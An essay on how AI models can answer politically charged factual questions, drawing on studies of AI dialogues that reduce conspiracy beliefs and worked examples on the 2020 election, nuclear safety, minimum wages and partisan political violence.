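In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the evidence each person had given. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that the method also works on beliefs deeply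 rooted in prejudice.

The result could have come from the evidence, or from the model's politeness, its apparent neutrality or the back-and-forth of a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average initial rating was about 81.

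| What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Argued after participants learned of its aim | 9.1 |
| Argued in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| Said the theory was false but gave no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
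| **Experiment 2** | |
| Argued with evidence over several turns | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Discussed something unrelated | 1.4 |

Leaving out the evidence was the only change that made a clear difference. The first experiment couldn't reliably detect gaps smaller than six or seven points between versions, so tone or length may have smaller effects. Still, a model apparently doesn't have to try to persuade anyone. A short message that gives relevant evidence has most of the effect, while a bare verdict has little. That counts against the crudest version of stating the facts, in which the model says only that a claim is false.

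People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But in three experiments with 2,594 people, even those with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points more than people who had discussed something else. The effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the uncertainty range was from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger, so a real gap between the parties is quite possible.

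These results don't show how directness affects trust. Costello and colleagues measured belief, not trust, and their paid participants had a reason to stay that an annoyed user doesn't. More people dropped out of the multi-turn argument (5.1%) than after the single message (0.8%). Most participants also kept their belief in a weaker form. In the second experiment, only 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale crossed to the "false" side after a full dialogue. Hall, Grimmer and Westwood found a preference for neutral answers, but most of their questions were about what the country should do, so their finding doesn't settle the question either.

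The same findings should worry anyone who runs a large model. If evidence is what persuades people, mistaken evidence presumably persuades them too, and the participants would have had no easy way to tell the difference.

### Was the 2020 US election stolen?

"Stolen" can mean that fraud or miscounting gave Joe Biden a win he hadn't earned, or that the rules were unfair to Donald Trump. The first is a factual claim, and it is false. Georgia counted its presidential ballots three times, once by hand. A review that Arizona Republicans commissioned in the state's largest county found slightly more votes for Biden than the official count did. The Associated Press looked for fraud in six closely fought states and found fewer than 475 possible cases, while Biden won the closest of those states by more than 10,000 votes.

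Judges did dismiss many of Trump's lawsuits on procedural grounds without examining the evidence, and this is the other side's best reply. But a group of conservative former judges, senators and lawyers reviewed 64 of the cases and found that 30 had included a hearing on the merits. Trump's side won one of those, and it involved too few votes to change the result.

A good answer would be:

> No, Biden won. Recounts and audits, some of them run by Republicans, found nothing that would change the result in any state. Some illegal votes were cast, as in most elections, but far too few to matter. Judges dismissed many of Trump's lawsuits on procedural grounds, but he also lost nearly all of those they heard in full. Several states changed their voting rules during the pandemic, and people still argue about whether officials had the authority to do that. You can think those changes were wrong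 and still accept that Trump didn't get more votes.

The answer opens with "No" because the evidence is about as strong as it gets in politics. Adding "most experts believe" would make the claim sound weaker than it is.

### Is nuclear power safer than coal?

Our World in Data, a research group that compiles global statistics, estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power causes 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal kills people mostly through air pollution, which is much less visible than a reactor accident. The comparison is awkward for parts of both parties, since opposition to nuclear power has come mainly from the left and support for coal from the right.

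The nuclear figure depends on how many cancer deaths Chernobyl eventually causes, which nobody can count directly. If the total were 60,000, or 15 times the World Health Organization's estimate for the people most exposed, it would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because nuclear plants have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1960s. Coal would still be about 40 times as deadly. Coal plants with modern filters are much cleaner than average, so the gap is smaller in some countries.

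> Yes, nuclear power is much safer than coal if you mean deaths for the same amount of electricity. Coal kills roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear kills well under one, even on pessimistic estimates for Chernobyl. Cleaner coal plants narrow the gap but don't close it. Nuclear also has risks that a death rate leaves out. An accident can empty whole towns, and the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. How much those risks should count, and whether new reactors are worth the money, are separate questions.

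The model can answer this question almost as bluntly as the one about the election, but only because its answer defines "safer". Someone who cares most about the worst possible accident could accept all the figures and still prefer coal or, more likely, another energy source.

### What do minimum-wage rises do to employment?

The evidence on whether higher minimum wages reduce employment doesn't support a blunt answer. The economists David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed research on the United States and found that about 79% of the studies' preferred estimates linked higher minimum wages to fewer jobs. Doruk Cengiz and three co-authors studied 138 state-level increases between 1979 and 2016 and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed in the five years after an increase. The leading economists in Koehler's table were almost evenly split.

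Counting studies won't settle whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, because many of the negative estimates are small and journals may be more likely to publish a clear effect than a null one. The effect also depends on the size of the increase. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a national minimum wage of $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty. It gave a two-thirds chance that job losses would be between about zero and 3.7 million, so either party can quote the end of the range it prefers.

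> Moderate minimum wage increases probably cause few job losses, and possibly none. Large ones are riskier, especially where wages are low, and there is less evidence about them. Economists disagree about the effects. Most US studies find some job losses, but one of the largest found almost no change. Most affected workers would earn more, but some might lose work or hours. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much weight you give to the gains and the losses, which research can't settle.

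This resembles the answer of a model that presents both sides by default, but here the model based its answer on the studies and still identifies which outcome is more likely.

### Which side commits more political violence?

Grok's answer in June 2025 was that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier since 2016. This fits the figures in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS collected data on 750 terrorist attacks and plots from January 1994 to July 4, 2025. For the period since 2016, it counted 41 by the left and, as Axios' *Study* (2025) reported, 152 by the right.

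But the same brief found that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, by five to one, for the first time in more than 30 years. None of the five killed anyone, while the right-wing attack killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. A person could therefore cite the same think-tank brief and truthfully report that either side was more violent.

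Other counts differ in what they include. *Politically Motivated Killers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers only fatal attacks from 1975 to 2025. *Murder and Extremism*, from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, counts killings by people with ties to extremist movements.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
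| CSIS | 2016 to July 4, 2025 | Attacks and plots | 41 | 152 |
| CSIS | Decade to mid-2025 | Deaths | 13 | 112 |
| CSIS | January 1 to July 4, 2025 | Attacks and plots | 5 | 1 |
| CSIS | January 1 to July 4, 2025 | Deaths | 0 | 2 |
| Cato Institute | 1975–2025, without 9/11 | Deaths | 68 | 363 |
| Cato Institute | 1975–2025, without 9/11 or Oklahoma City | Deaths | 68 | 195 |
| ADL | 2024 | Killings by people with extremist ties | 0 | 13 |

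Right-wing attackers killed more people than left-wing attackers in every row, but the ratio depends heavily on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, nearly half of the right's total in the Cato data. Without it, the ratio falls from 5.3 to 2.9. Islamist attackers killed 3,118 people, more than both sides together, though 2,979 of those victims died on 9/11. The Cato Institute warns that a few attacks account for so many of the deaths that a single one could reverse the order of left and right.

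A comparison of five incidents with one is even less reliable. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) objected that the far right had averaged about 20 plots and attacks a year over the previous decade, compared with four for the far left. Incidents on the left did increase, but from a low base, and much of the reversal came from a sudden drop on the right that CSIS itself expected to be temporary.

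Whether a killing counts as left-wing or right-wing can depend on the definitions used. CSIS counts the murder of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 as left-wing terrorism. The ADL attributes all 13 extremist killings it counted that year to the right, so it can't have counted Thompson's murder as left-wing. Both CSIS and Cato put incels, men who resent women because they can't find partners, on the right and various kinds of Black nationalism or supremacy on the left, though neither category has much to do with the Republican or Democratic Party.

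Researchers also have to decide how harmful an act must be to count. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, said in The Public's Radio's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* that his team focused on risk to life. So it left out arson attacks on Tesla, which would probably have added to the left's total, and swastikas on synagogues, which would probably have added to the right's. Cato leaves out hate crimes with no wider political goal, while the Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S* includes violence meant to marginalize a group in its definition.

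A count that includes more kinds of incidents can give a very different result. *Foreign, Domestic, and Homegrown Violent Extremism* (2025), from the Republican-chaired House Committee on Homeland Security, attributes 61% of 4,503 incidents in the first eight months of 2025 to far-left ideology. The figure comes from a chart under a heading about global antisemitism. It does not measure the left's share of American terrorism and is not comparable with counts that do.

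Vice President J. D. Vance called it "just a statistical fact" that political violence is a bigger problem on the left, after polls found that liberals were more willing to say it could be justified. Polls like these measure opinions about violence, and they measure them poorly. The Cato Institute reports that when a researcher asked respondents what they had in mind, many were thinking of court orders or of resisting a dictator.

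Conservatives have challenged the Cato count. Baptist News Global's *Conservatives condemn report citing conservative political violence* lists the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, among the critics. The version they criticized attributed 391 deaths to the right and 65 to the left. Cato then tightened its rules, had four people classify the attackers independently, and arrived at 363 and 68. The critics were right that there were mistakes, but correcting them barely changed the balance between right and left.

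Researchers disagree about how many people died in attacks in 2025. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, counted 39 attacks with 50 deaths, plus 35 plots. CSIS counted 40 attacks with 31 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026). The extra deaths in the first count probably come largely from attackers with no clear political aim, such as school shooters in online groups that celebrate violence for its own sake. Zoschak and Keneally don't sort the 74 incidents into left and right, and couldn't identify a motive for 32 of them. However, they noted that incidents linked to left-wing causes rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2025, including the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

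Kleinfeld (2026) argues in *Political Violence Overview 2026* that the question of which side is more violent is becoming outdated, because most recent attackers draw on a mix of ideas and many have mental health problems. Extreme violence has also shifted between sides before, from segregationists in the 1950s to the far left in the 1960s and 1970s and then back to the right. Byman, Margolis and colleagues (2026) also describe lone actors with niche or blended ideologies in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*. A model should mention this but still answer the question, since the older attacks are much easier to classify.

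> Right-wing attackers have killed more people in the United States than left-wing attackers have, over both the past ten years and the past fifty. By one count, right-wing attackers killed 112 people in the decade to mid-2025 and left-wing attackers killed 13. Left-wing attacks increased in 2025 and outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of that year, but the count was five attacks to one, which is too few to show a lasting change. The totals depend on what counts as political and on a few very deadly attacks. Many recent attackers don't fit either side, and these numbers are very weak evidence about ordinary Democrats or Republicans.

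That answer should include a date, because CSIS warns in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that it has since refined its rules and its earlier figures may not match the current data. A model that learned "five to one" in training should look up the current figures before repeating that ratio.

### The steps, and what happens if the parties swap places

All four answers follow the same procedure:

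1. Separate the factual question from the value question, and say which meaning of a vague word the answer uses.
2. Answer the factual part first, as confidently as the evidence allows.
3. Name the best evidence on the other side, and explain why it does or doesn't change the answer.
4. Leave the value choice to the user.
5. Imagine the same evidence with the parties swapped, and check that the answer would be just as firm.

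The last step catches mistakes that the others miss, because a writer can follow the first four in good faith and still demand more proof from one side. Sometimes there is a real example to use for the swap. In 2018 many Democrats told pollsters that Russia had tampered with the vote count to help Trump win in 2016. Russia did try to influence that election, with propaganda and stolen emails, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that it had changed any votes. A model that answers "No" about 2020 should also answer "No" about altered votes in 2016, and it should add the true part of the story as readily in one case as in the other.

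Otherwise the model has to imagine the same evidence with the sides reversed. Suppose the left had killed 112 people over the decade and the right 13, and that the right had then led by five incidents to one in half a year. An even-handed model would still open with the decade's totals and say that five incidents are too few to draw a conclusion from. It would also report the totals with and without a left-wing equivalent of the Oklahoma City bombing. If the model would instead open with "a worrying surge on the right", its original answer was probably too easy on the left.

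A model that checks its answer for political bias by swapping the names in a question also has to swap the evidence. If it only replaced "Trump" with "Clinton" in the question about 2020, it would be asking about an election that never happened, and a different answer wouldn't show bias.

### Correcting people who didn't ask

A user who wants help with a flyer that mentions a stolen election hasn't invited a correction, unlike one who asks whether the election was stolen. A model that corrects every false claim in its conversations will probably correct one side more. In the 2019 panel of viral news, about 55 of the false statements helped the right and 28 helped the left, so a model that corrected all of them would have contradicted the right's claims about twice as often.

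Comparing the share of each side's false claims that the model corrects is fairer than equalizing the total number of corrections, which would require it to let 27 of the right's 55 false claims pass. If the model corrected 50 of the right's 55 false claims and 14 of the left's 28, the rates would be 91% and 50%, which is slant even though every correction was accurate. Evaluators should also count how often the model "corrects" a claim that is true.

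A model doesn't have to correct every false claim. Someone who asks for help with the grammar of a message to a cousin hasn't asked for a political discussion, and a model that starts one will seem like a scold. A reasonable rule is to speak up when the false claim affects the task or could mislead other people. If a flyer for a public meeting says that crime is at a record high, the model should point out once, with a source, that it isn't, suggest accurate wording, and help with the rest. It should do the same for a flyer claiming that police killed more than 1,000 unarmed Black men in 2019.

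This rule will still annoy some people more than others. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had agreed to discuss their beliefs with an AI, so their willingness to change their minds doesn't show how people react to a correction during another task. Keeping corrections short probably helps, and nothing in the experiments suggests that shorter replies are less convincing.

### Making the best case for a position that rests on a false claim

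Suppose a student has to argue in a debate that the 2020 election was stolen, and asks a model to write the speech. Refusing would be unhelpful and leave the student no better prepared to understand the tens of millions of Americans who believe the claim. But writing the speech as a believer might, including invented ballot dumps, would spread false evidence.

It helps to check which factual claims a position depends on. The case for stricter voting rules can rest on public confidence, on the rare proven cases of fraud, or on the view that elections should have tighter rules than most things. It doesn't depend on the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, so a model can make the case at full strength without saying anything false. Similarly, someone who wants to close nuclear plants can argue from cost, waste and the consequences of a rare disaster, and leave out the comparison with coal.

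If the position is the false claim itself, the model can present its supporters' arguments and attribute them with phrases such as "Trump's lawyers argued that..." or "supporters point to...". The attribution should be in the sentences, not just in a warning at the top, because people copy the text without the warning. The strongest honest version would stress the rule changes, the narrow margins in three states and the lawsuits that never got a full hearing. The model should also include the facts that defeat the argument, because a debater needs to know what the other team will say.

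The model shouldn't make up evidence, even for an exercise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so invented facts are most likely to appear when a user asks for the strongest possible case. The model can write a speech for an openly fictional politician, since nobody will take the character's numbers for the model's own. If the user wants to post the same speech on a real local party's page, the model should write a version that attributes its claims, whichever party it is.
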